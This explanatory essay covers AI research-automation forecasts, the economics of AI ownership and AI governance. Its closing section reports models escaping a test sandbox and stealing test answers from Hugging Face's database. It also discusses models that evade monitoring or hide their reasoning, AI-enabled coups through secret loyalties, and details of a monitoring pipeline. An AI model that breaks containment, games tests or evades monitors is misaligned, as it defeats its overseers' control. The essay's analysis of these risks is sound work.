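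Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, two founders of Google DeepMind, use the term AGI for different things. By "minimal AGI", Legg means AI that can do the kinds of mental work people typically can. He gives it a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, a figure Digg reported was provisional (*Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, November 2026). Hassabis requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. One test he has proposed is whether an AI system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity (*'It's Soon'*, The Free Press Journal, October 2026). Most people couldn't do that, so his standard is much higher than Legg's.

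AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects even faster progress if nobody slows development down, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

| Forecaster | Event | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|
| Clark, Anthropic | AI could build its own successor with nobody involved | 30% by 2027, at least 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Legg, Google DeepMind | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
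| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years of October 2026 |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| Christiano, independent of the companies' forecasts | Superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government | One in three within a year of November 2026 |

OpenAI's date is a target, and companies set targets partly to motivate staff and attract money. We can't infer from the date how likely OpenAI considers success.

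### Why Patel changed his mind and Erdil mostly didn't

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, once put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 60%, according to the Limitless Podcast. Earlier in 2026, he would still have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

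Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, bases his forecast mainly on mathematics, though he also cites METR's report and the companies' own figures. AI had solved famous mathematical problems through persistence and by connecting known ideas, without having to ask deep new questions. Patel argues that this skill at solving well-defined problems could be worth more to AI companies than to mathematicians. Mathematicians value a proof partly for the understanding it brings, whereas AI companies mostly want methods that train better models and don't much care whether anyone understands why the methods work.

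The comparison is weakest on the cost of checking, because an AI company may need thousands of chips to find out whether a training method works at full size. Patel still has some of his earlier doubts. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says it's "totally wrong" to think that current models can automate all white-collar work, because they lack basic abilities to learn on the job.

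Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, has seen the same evidence but expects full automation much later, with a median of 2040. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a discussion between Erdil and Kokotajlo. Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that, within three years, AI will set off a software-only explosion leading to superintelligence. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil doesn't think the evidence yet shows that better AI researchers could keep accelerating progress with a fixed stock of chips and human data.

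Even Erdil, a prominent sceptic, has shortened his forecast a great deal. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, he thought it would take about 30 years to automate everything that people can do remotely. His new date is some 15 years earlier. He also makes predictions for 2027 that are specific enough to check. He expects AI that can beat any game sold on the Steam store, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

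### Too slow on tests, too fast on consequences

AI has often solved problems with checkable answers sooner than people forecast, but these successes have often changed work outside of tests more slowly than people expected.

The clearest cases of forecasters underestimating AI are in mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. One would expect a few such surprises in a tournament with 172 questions, but a similar one followed. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reported a 60% chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, which is about 6% a year if the chance is the same each year for 15 years. AI helped solve one within the first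 year.

The panel also underestimated the growth of time horizons. In spring 2026, the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would complete tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

Older models based on compute were wrong in the same direction. According to a review quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra and Davidson predicted the growth in spending on chips fairly well but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the actual rate was 200%. Over five years, algorithms would become 3.7 times as efficient at the assumed rate and 243 times at the actual one.

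Other forecasts, including some about test performance, predicted faster progress than occurred. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had seen good arguments for a time horizon of 8 hours by August 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), he wrote that progress had been somewhat faster than before but had included no very large jumps. He later underestimated how well AIs would do on easily checked programming tasks. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he reports that time horizons on these tasks were about 20 times as long as on METR's, when he had expected them to be four times as long.

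The best-known prediction about work in AI companies came in March 2025, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By Anthropic's own figures, AI's share of the company's merged code passed 90% in September 2026, a year after that period ended. Amodei didn't define his prediction precisely, and Anthropic's leaders had claimed 90% earlier by including scripts and experiments. But if he meant all the world's code, he was even further off.

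Forecasts about the wider economy have also predicted change too soon. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still need them. In January 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produced. A year later, most American firms still didn't use AI.

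*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario from April 2025, offers the most detailed record because it contains so many measurable predictions. It describes AI automating its own research during 2027, which Kokotajlo and colleagues considered the most likely year, although their median dates were later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to 75%. By August, they put it at 70–90%.

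This average hides large differences. A discussion on Second Thoughts notes that, by the scenario authors' own estimate, AI's uplift to research was 17% of what they had predicted, while AI companies' revenue was 80% of the prediction and later overtook it. In November, the AI Futures Project concluded from METR's report that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Real uplift has surely grown, but such a large swing within a year also shows how poorly anyone can measure it.

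Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. Both groups predicted the 2025 benchmark scores about equally well, so a good record on benchmarks doesn't show whose dates to trust. The groups disagree mainly about what high scores lead to, and one more year of scores can't test that.

### Why economists and AI researchers disagree

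AI researchers and economists often predict different events. An AI researcher may be forecasting when a system could do a job, while an economist may be forecasting when the effect will appear in national output. Even people forecasting the same economic event can give very different dates. When Erdil and Matthew Barnett both worked at Epoch AI, they discussed when growth in the United States would exceed 5% a year. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives Erdil's median as 2055–2060 and Barnett's as 2035–2040. Erdil expected common sense, physical work and long tasks to remain hard for AI long after it had mastered mathematics and coding.

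Views also differ on how quickly a new ability spreads, and on what happens to the people it replaces. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, has mapped the jobs debate by when people expect AI to complete many work tasks reliably and by how strongly they expect the economy to create new jobs. The map places three economists in different groups: Anton Korinek is with Amodei among the alarmed, Daron Acemoglu is among those who expect slower change, and David Autor is among the more optimistic.

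The main theoretical dispute is over weak links, and METR's report provides some evidence about it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a roughly twofold speed-up from extra AI labour rules out the strongest versions of the bottleneck view that he has seen economists endorse. Under the weak-links formula, if labour and compute count equally in AI research, unlimited labour with no extra compute could speed it up by at most 1.35 times when σ is 0.3, and at most twofold when σ is 0.5. A speed-up of 1.7 times would therefore rule out a σ of 0.3 but not 0.5, though at 0.5 AI companies would already be close to the limit.

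Davidson therefore thinks the report is a reason to shorten forecasts for automating AI research a lot, but to raise the estimated chance of an explosion afterwards only moderately, because compute could still become the bottleneck a little later.

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes a stronger objection. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but now thinks extra compute for experiments probably contributed to the acceleration. If so, AI labour contributed less to the speed-up, which weakens the case against strong bottlenecks. He adds that METR studied only progress towards automating AI research. Superintelligence would also require AI to master other fields, and many sceptics expect a shortage of data from those fields to slow that step. Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario depends on similar gaps across the whole economy, so one company's faster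 research is weak evidence against it.

### How far to discount a company's forecast

AI companies see new models first, which makes their forecasts well informed, but they are not neutral forecasters because they benefit when investors, customers and recruits believe that powerful AI is close.

Commercial interest can't explain most of the disagreement among forecasters. Kokotajlo and Christiano, both outsiders who want AI development slowed down, expect dramatic change at least as soon as Clark does. Erdil works for Google DeepMind and expects it much later. Outsiders can also be biased, since someone who has warned of danger for years may be quick to see it arriving. Many forecasters read the same evidence and each other's work.

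A company near a threshold in its own safety policy, as Anthropic was in August, has a reason to report less acceleration, even if it would rather report more to investors.

The discount applied to AI companies' forecasts should be largest for broad claims about jobs and the economy, where the companies know little more than anyone else and their leaders have predicted changes too early before. It should be smaller for near-term forecasts of their own models' abilities, though it still matters who decides whether a forecast came true. OpenAI, for example, wrote the definition of the "research intern" that it says it has built.

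## Who would own the capacity and receive the income

AI systems and robots don't earn wages. If they did most of the work, most of the income would go to the people who owned them or the resources they required, such as land, and the labour share of national income would fall. In the United States, that share had already fallen from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, according to *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026).

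Average pay can rise even if labour's share of income falls. If output per worker doubles while that share falls from 60% to 40%, average pay rises by a third.

### Wages while people are still needed

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy in which machines can do a growing share of tasks and people do the rest. Automating another task pushes wages up by raising output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. It also pushes them down, because the same number of people now share fewer tasks and human work becomes less scarce. Building more machines raises wages, because people then become the scarce input again.

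The table uses their equation with σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, set to 0.5. It assumes that a machine is exactly as good as a person at any task it can do. A wage of 1 is what a machine earns once machines can do every task.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage, 4 machines per worker | Labour share | Wage, 16 machines per worker | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.3 | 90% | 2.6 | 97% |
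| 60% | 2.6 | 64% | 4.8 | 88% |
| 80% | 1 | 20% | 6.3 | 50% |
| 90% | 1 | 20% | 2.7 | 16% |
| 100% | 1 | 20% | 1 | 6% |

With four machines per worker, wages fall to their minimum once machines can do 80% of tasks. With 16 machines per worker, wages at that level of automation are more than six times as high, and they collapse later. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation.

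They also simulate the race over time. If machines take over about 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output and wages both grow by roughly 2% a year. If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete, while output growth reaches 18% a year. If full automation takes only five years, wages collapse after about three.

In Korinek and Suh's last scenario, machines quickly take over a large group of tasks and then progress slows. Wages collapse, but start to recover around the ninth year, once the economy has enough machines to make people scarce again. A crash in wages would therefore not prove that human work had lost its value for good. The timing depends on the speeds of automation they assumed, so it isn't a forecast.

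### Wages after machines can do everything

In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) compare the arrival of capable robots to immigration. If the newcomers have exactly the same skills as existing workers, wages return to their original level once there is enough equipment for everyone. If their skills differ, the two groups can specialise, and the total pay of the existing workers rises.

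Wages can rise even if labour's share of income falls close to zero, provided that people remain slightly different from machines in some useful way. If output per person rose 100-fold while the labour share fell from 60% to 3%, average pay would rise fivefold. If machines were perfect substitutes for people, wages would stagnate while output grew rapidly.

Wages could also fall. Investors might buy robots instead of equipment that people use, leaving workers with worse tools. Scarce natural resources could also lower wages, because people and machines would compete for land and minerals. When Korinek and Suh added a fixed resource that receives 10% of income, wages peaked after about ten years even in their gradual scenario.

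Customers may still want a person for some jobs. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sport, the arts and religious services, and point out that Americans still spend money on horses, though cars replaced them long ago. Korinek and Suh find that enough such jobs could keep wages growing. Nobody knows how much people would pay for such work, and a rich country's spending on human performers would do little for a factory worker in a poor one.

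Some households can also lose even when their country gains on average. In the model from *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), automation raises total consumption but lowers the consumption of households with few skills and little wealth, who lose wages and own too little to gain from higher profits. A tax high enough to stop automation would protect the wages of exposed workers but also cut total consumption by 15% and the capital stock by 39%.

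### Would inequality keep growing?

In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn better returns than the poor. Most economists thought this process would limit itself. Capital needs workers to use it, and a worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer, so as the rich accumulate more capital, their returns fall and wages rise.

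Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that under full automation, capital such as robots would no longer need more workers to make it useful. Income would then depend on who owns capital, and ownership is far more unequal than pay. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Houses make up much of the wealth of poorer Americans, and a cheap house contributes nothing to an automated supply chain.

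Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income could settle at about 0.95 if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest recorded in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But people save at different rates. If two families start with equal wealth and earn 20% a year on it, but one spends half of that income and the other spends none, the second will be 5.7 times as rich as the first after 20 years.

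Unequal access to investments would widen the gap further. Private companies, whose shares most people can't buy, held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is to attract investment with underused labour.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income but doubts that it will reach 100%. For capital to keep outgrowing labour forever, an additional machine must always earn enough to cover its loss of value and the return savers want for waiting. If new models make AI hardware lose 30% of its value each year and savers want 3%, every additional machine must return more than 33% a year, however many there already are. Binder's estimate that an automated economy could double in about a year suggests that machines might earn this much at first, but it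 is little evidence of whether they would still do so after land or energy became scarce.

Albrecht also objects to Trammell and Patel's remedy, a steep global tax on capital. If savers insist on a 5% return after tax and the government takes half of all returns, investors will build only machines that earn at least 10% before tax. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, so part of the tax falls on wages.

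This objection matters during the transition to full automation, but not after it. In the wage table, going from 16 machines per worker to 4 cuts the wage from 6.3 to 1 if machines can do 80% of tasks, but the wage is 1 either way if machines can do everything. A capital tax could therefore hurt workers badly during the transition, though they might still come out ahead if the government paid them the revenue.

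In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz relays economist Tom Holden's view that governments should care about unequal consumption rather than unequal wealth, and so should tax spending. Trammell and Patel agree that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally, would not discourage saving, but it would let ownership keep concentrating. Mowshowitz thinks a much richer economy could support everyone with a very small tax. World output is now about $14,000 per person a year. If it rose tenfold, a 5% tax shared equally would give each person $7,000 a year. He is much less confident that today's property rights would survive, or that people would still be able to collect the tax.

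### Models, chips, energy, land and data

Owners earn most from whatever is scarce and hard to copy. AI models are expensive to create but cheap to copy, so their owners' income depends on keeping rivals from offering something similar. Chips and robots are harder to copy because factories have to make each one. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, therefore expect the share of income going to AI software to jump at first and then shrink towards zero, as the hardware it runs on becomes the bottleneck. Their forecast assumes that software keeps improving faster than people can build hardware.

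Korinek and Suh expect high returns on chips to fade too. When chips are scarce, their owners can charge high prices, which encourage others to build more until chips earn no more than other equipment. This could take many years because chip factories are slow to build. Owners of power stations and grid connections are in a similar position.

Nobody can manufacture more land, so landowners could gain most in the very long run. For now, natural resources account for only about 5% of income. Trammell and Patel note that the price of a typical American house buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Energy use is also far from its physical limit, because the Earth receives more than 5,000 times as much energy from sunlight as people use.

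Data could stay valuable longer than models. Trammell and Korinek suggest that automated researchers might run short of information that comes only from real activity, such as how a treatment works in patients or why a production line fails. Hospitals and manufacturers that hold this information could then demand a share of the profits from discoveries that depend on it.

### One dominant company or many

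The main reason to expect concentration is the fixed cost of training a model. If training costs $10 billion, a company with a billion customers needs $10 from each to recover it, while a company with 10 million needs $1,000 from each. Growiec and colleagues add that a successful model can spread to all the available hardware almost at once, so the best product can take most of the market.

Automated research could strengthen the leader's position, since its own staff get its best model first. If the leader's research doubled in speed and its rivals' didn't, its lead would grow over the next year by a year's worth of progress at the old pace. A larger research budget would also help it, especially if Whitfill and Wu's less optimistic estimate is right and extra researchers can't make up for a lack of experiments.

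One argument against concentration is that AI prices fall quickly. Epoch AI estimates that they fall 13-fold a year, and at that rate a service that costs $100 today would cost about $28 in six months. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the best private ones. A company that charges a high price for an ability therefore has little time before customers can get it elsewhere for much less. Most of the benefit then goes to customers, including companies that use AI to make other products.

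Falling prices are weaker evidence about research. A hospital may be happy with last year's model at a thirteenth of the price, but a company trying to build the next model needs the best one. Competition could therefore keep ordinary AI services cheap while one or two companies pull ahead in research. Rivals might still catch up by hiring the leader's staff, copying published methods or training on its models' answers.

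### Who owns the companies, compute and inventions

Computing power is already concentrated, though no single company has most of it. In a 2025 count of large AI computing clusters, Epoch AI found that about 75% of the capacity was in the United States and 15% in China. Companies owned about 80% of it, and governments and universities owned most of the rest. The count covered only a fraction of the world's AI chips, so the percentages are rough. Chinese companies have tried to make up for a shortage of chips partly by training models more efficiently. They also release many of the strongest open-weight models.

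OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and other companies. A large part of what their customers pay therefore goes to the owners of data centres and chips.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the business. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. These percentages fall when OpenAI sells new shares. With a 26% stake, the Foundation would receive $260 million of every $1 billion in dividends and could spend it on charitable work.

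Anthropic belongs to its founders, staff and investors, including Amazon and Google. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, has the right to elect a majority of the board. This gives the Trust influence over the company's decisions but, unlike the OpenAI Foundation's stake, doesn't direct a share of the profits to charity.

*Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, October 2026) described both companies as approaching public share offerings worth trillions of dollars. The offerings would partly address Trammell and Patel's worry about private markets, because ordinary savers could buy shares. But people without savings would get nothing, and early investors would already have collected the gains from the companies' first years.

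Patent law also complicates ownership because it was written for human inventors. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested this with patent applications naming his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. A US appeals court ruled against him in 2022, as did the UK Supreme Court in 2023. South Africa granted him a patent in 2021, but its patent office doesn't examine whether an invention qualifies for one.

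American patent guidance from November 2025 treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment. A chemist who forms a definite idea of a new compound with an AI system's help can still be its inventor, and the chemist's employer will usually own the patent under the employment contract. The maker of the AI model gets no share unless a contract grants one.

Nobody could patent an AI system's invention in the United States unless a person had contributed enough to count as an inventor. Rivals could freely copy an unpatented invention once they learned how it worked, so a company might keep its method secret. Secrecy would favour large companies that can use their discoveries themselves without having to sell them. Fully automated research could therefore make inventions cheaper for everyone, or lead companies to hide more of them.

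### Promises to share a windfall

A windfall clause is an AI company's promise to give away part of its profits if they become enormous. The promise costs little unless that happens, so the company's owners may be willing to make it early.

Suppose world output is $100 trillion a year and a company promises to give away half of any profits above 1% of that. If its profits were $3 trillion, it would give away $1 trillion, or about $120 for each person in the world. That would matter a great deal to the poorest people, but it wouldn't replace anyone's wages in a rich country.

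A company can break or rewrite such a promise when keeping it becomes expensive. OpenAI once limited investors' returns, starting at 100 times their money, with any excess going to its nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation. It removed the limit in its 2025 restructuring and gave the Foundation ordinary shares instead.

### Public wealth funds

A public wealth fund gives the state a lasting stake. Governments usually create such funds to manage a budget surplus or a windfall, often from commodities, according to the magazine Prospect. Norway and Alaska built theirs with oil revenue.

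US Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the public take a 50% stake in major AI companies, creating a fund worth $7 trillion. That is roughly $20,600 for each of about 340 million Americans. If the fund paid out 4% a year, each person would receive about $820 annually. The payment would grow with the companies' profits and shrink if the AI boom ended.

Public ownership has attracted support from people who are not usually allies. Cappelletti and Kim (2026), in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*, report that OpenAI's Sam Altman told Sanders he supported public ownership but not a stake as high as 50%. President Trump spoke of a "partnership with the American public", and his administration had already taken a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes another proposal, in which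 OpenAI would donate shares to a public fund, but Anthropic was not taking part.

Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that a government with so much at stake would have a reason never to let these companies fail, and might hesitate to regulate them strictly or help their rivals. Cameron adds that technology companies are very different from the industries behind Norway's and Alaska's funds. An oil field keeps its value when the state takes half the revenue, but an AI company may lose staff and investors.

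### Taxes on capital, compute and AI services

Korinek and Lockwood (2026) recommend different taxes at different stages. As long as people do most of the consumption, they would mainly tax consumption, because taxing chips or robots discourages investment. For example, a household would pay tax on its AI subscription, but a hospital using the same system to schedule operations would not. They would also tax rents, meaning profits beyond the return an investor requires, since this need not reduce investment.

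A "token tax" is a tax on each unit of text or other output that an AI model produces. Growiec and colleagues think it could reduce inequality for a while but would later raise very little revenue. If AI software receives 10% of national income, a 30% tax on it raises 3% of national income. If hardware becomes the bottleneck and software's share falls to 1%, the same tax raises 0.3%.

Korinek and Lockwood also consider a more distant future in which AI systems control most capital and reinvest it for their own purposes. Taxing human consumption would then miss most of the economy, so people would have to decide how much of the AI systems' capital to take each year. The best rate in their model is

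1 − β^s × G^(s−1)

Here β is how much people value consumption next year compared with this year, G is the factor by which AI capital grows each year without the tax, and s measures how willing people are to postpone consumption. With β at 0.96, G at 1.2 and s at 0.5, the tax rate is about 11%. AI capital would then grow by 7% a year instead of 20%. Less patient people would choose a higher rate, leaving less AI capital to tax later.

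The hardest practical problem with taxing capital is that investors can move it to another country. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries who sends all new investment to the one with lower taxes. At a 5% return, it takes about a decade for the low-tax country to have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other. At a 100% return, it takes a year. In a fast-growing economy, a country that taxes capital alone might therefore collect little.

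Governments could distribute the revenue as a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. Growiec and colleagues report that people in trials generally worked only slightly less, but that no country has adopted a universal basic income permanently. They warn that a fixed payment would become trivial in a fast-growing economy unless it rose with output or capital. Most countries already tax company profits and several tax digital services, but the token tax is still a proposal.

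### Giving everyone shares

Universal basic capital gives people assets instead of cash. Under one scheme that Growiec and colleagues describe, large companies would transfer part of their shares to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. People could not sell or accumulate these, a rule meant to keep the shares from gradually ending up with the rich again.

Korinek and Lockwood see broad ownership as a kind of insurance that doesn't require the government to predict how AI will turn out. If AI falls short of expectations, the shares pay little, but people still have their wages. If AI replaces much human work, the shares pay more just as wages and the taxes on them decline.

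Somebody has to give up the shares, however, and investors who expect the state to demand more shares later may invest less in new companies. Governments can avoid this by buying shares at market prices, but then they need to raise the money.

The United States has adopted a small version. A 2025 law provides $1,000 in an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. By the child's eighteenth birthday, the money would grow to about $3,400 at a return of 7% a year, or about $27,000 at 20%. The accounts hold funds of publicly traded American shares, so they do not benefit from the growth of companies that stay private. The account owners can also eventually sell.

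### Public compute

In a public compute program, a government buys or rents AI chips and gives universities, small companies or public services time on them. This shares the means of doing research but not the profits. It could support work that AI companies have little reason to do, such as research on diseases that mainly affect poor people, and make the results available to everyone.

Several governments have started to provide researchers with AI computing capacity. The United States launched a pilot of its National AI Research Resource in 2024, and Britain opened the Isambard-AI supercomputer in 2025. Isambard-AI has 5,448 AI chips, less than 3% of the roughly 200,000 that Elon Musk's company xAI had in its Memphis data centre that year.

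Keeping up would be expensive. Albrecht considers it plausible that AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year, and at that rate a public computer would be worth about half its purchase price after two years. A government that wanted its scientists to have nearly the best computing available would have to budget for chips every year, as it does for salaries, and would also need access to good models to run on them.

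## Who would direct and restrain it

Owning automated research is different from controlling it. The OpenAI Foundation holds about a quarter of OpenAI's shares but can appoint and remove the whole board, while most other shareholders have a claim on profits and little say. Whoever controls the research decides what to study, how fast to proceed and when to stop. OpenAI reports that people still make these decisions there. But those people are few, and the public didn't choose them.

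### Power that needs fewer people

Anyone who seizes a country by force needs soldiers who obey, officials who keep working and engineers who keep the power on, and any of them can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, argues that AI could remove this check by doing the work of people who might refuse. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only one person. Someone at an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty, which would spread to the military and government systems that use them. Or a few executives or officials could keep the strongest models to themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons.

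AI companies still depend on their researchers. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier, according to SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*. Their employers have to take it seriously because the signatories could resign. If a company had fully automated its AI R&D, a threat to resign would put little pressure on it.

The coup argument depends on AI that can replace the people whose refusal could stop a coup, and today's systems mostly can't. Capable robots are still scarce, so armies and power grids run on people. Giving a model a secret loyalty requires no robots, but several engineers would have to help or fail to notice. Keeping the best models for a small group works only while rivals are well behind, but open-weight models currently trail by months. That gap could widen if one company automates its research before the others.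 Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend auditing models for hidden loyalties, training them to refuse to help with a coup, and giving several parts of government access to strong models, so that a plot would again need many people's cooperation.

People could also lose influence without anyone plotting to take it. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil. Governments that rely on oil revenue need little from their citizens, and many have invested less in them than governments that rely on taxes. In the United States, personal income and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of federal revenue, so the government loses money when people are too ill or badly educated to work. If most revenue came from the owners of chips and models, the government would have less financial reason to keep people healthy and educated.

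*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to companies and culture. Each decision an institution makes to replace people with AI may be sensible, but it leaves the institution with less reason to respond to people. The effects can also reinforce each other. A company that employs almost nobody may lobby for rules that suit it, and a government that gets most of its revenue from such companies has good reason to agree.

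Both arguments assume that governments serve people largely because they need their work. Pensioners are a counterexample. They do little paid work but do well in rich democracies because they vote and own property, though they also have working relatives who expect to retire one day. Norway is another counterexample, because it had strong courts and elections before it found oil and still has them, though most adult Norwegians still work and pay taxes. No modern state has governed a population whose work it didn't need. If people's bargaining power is going to shrink, their best chance of securing lasting rights is before it does.

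### Systems that escape human direction

AI systems might also act against the wishes of everyone, including the company that built them. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when the models found an unknown flaw in its software and escaped the sealed test environment. They then broke into the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took the answers to the test. Park (2026) describes these events in *OpenAI, 자동화 연구 인턴 목표 달성 발표와 함께 공개한 사내 측정치*, a summary on a Korean programming forum.

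The models were cheating on a test, not seeking power, and people regained control, so the incident is evidence of weak containment rather than of unstoppable systems. A model that behaved well whenever it detected monitoring would be more dangerous. One of the main ways to catch such a model is to read the reasoning it writes as it works, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warns that this method is becoming less reliable. Advanced models can manipulate this text, and can complete some complex tasks without writing out their reasoning (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

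Anthropic describes two ways automated research could affect AI safety. In one, rare faults in today's models become more frequent and less well understood as the models build their successors. In the other, well-behaved models find safety methods that people had missed. Anthropic says it is least certain about this part of the future.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

The largest AI companies have written policies that name levels of AI R&D ability at which they should take more precautions.

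| Company | Threshold for AI R&D |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The pace of AI progress doubles |
| OpenAI (2025 policy) | AI matches a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind (2025 policy) | AI substantially speeds up progress compared with the past; a higher level applies when AI can fully automate the work of any of the company's AI research teams at a competitive cost |

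The same acceleration could cross one company's threshold and not another's. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress became 1.9 times as fast, which is close to Anthropic's threshold but far below OpenAI's threshold of five times. Measuring the pace also takes time. If progress ran at five times the 2024 pace and OpenAI waited three months to be sure, it would make as much progress as in 15 months at the 2024 pace before the threshold took effect.

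The companies also judge for themselves whether they have crossed a threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which Cotra writes that Anthropic appears to have already passed the point its policy calls "dramatic acceleration". In May, METR had found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated R&D, partly because it didn't account for the chance of a large acceleration before full automation.

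A company can also change its policy. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop alone while competitors continued (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). He may be right, but a promise that lapses when rivals speed up is weakest during a race, which is when it is most needed.

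### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI let outsiders examine their work from within. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

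In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's autumn assessment of the company, though METR had the right to disclose this and to say which findings depended on that evidence. Readers know which findings are affected but can't check whether the redacted evidence supports them. Lorica adds that METR's own access to internal systems and unreleased models had limits. Mowshowitz passes on the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see what the company withheld.

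METR has less power than a bank examiner, who works for a regulator that can restrict the bank's business. METR can only publish its findings or leave. Evaluators also depend on employees talking to them freely. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), one of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. The three dispute OpenAI's account, and OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

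### What companies disclose about oversight and compute

Besides the R&D Automation Index, Anthropic's September measurements covered how well the company can oversee and intervene in its agents' actions, and how it divides its compute. In a passage Wheatley quotes, the company calls compute one of the most verifiable inputs to AI R&D. Chips are physical and draw power, so an inspector can count them more easily than ideas.

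How the chips are used is harder to establish. For example, training a model to follow instructions more honestly makes it both safer and more useful to customers, so a company could count the compute as safety work or as product development. Published shares of compute are comparable between companies only if the companies classify such work in the same way. Chan and colleagues suggest asking directly whether oversight is keeping up with the research.

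OpenAI has published more detail on its monitoring. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. So an agent could keep working for about an hour after the system first detects a concern.

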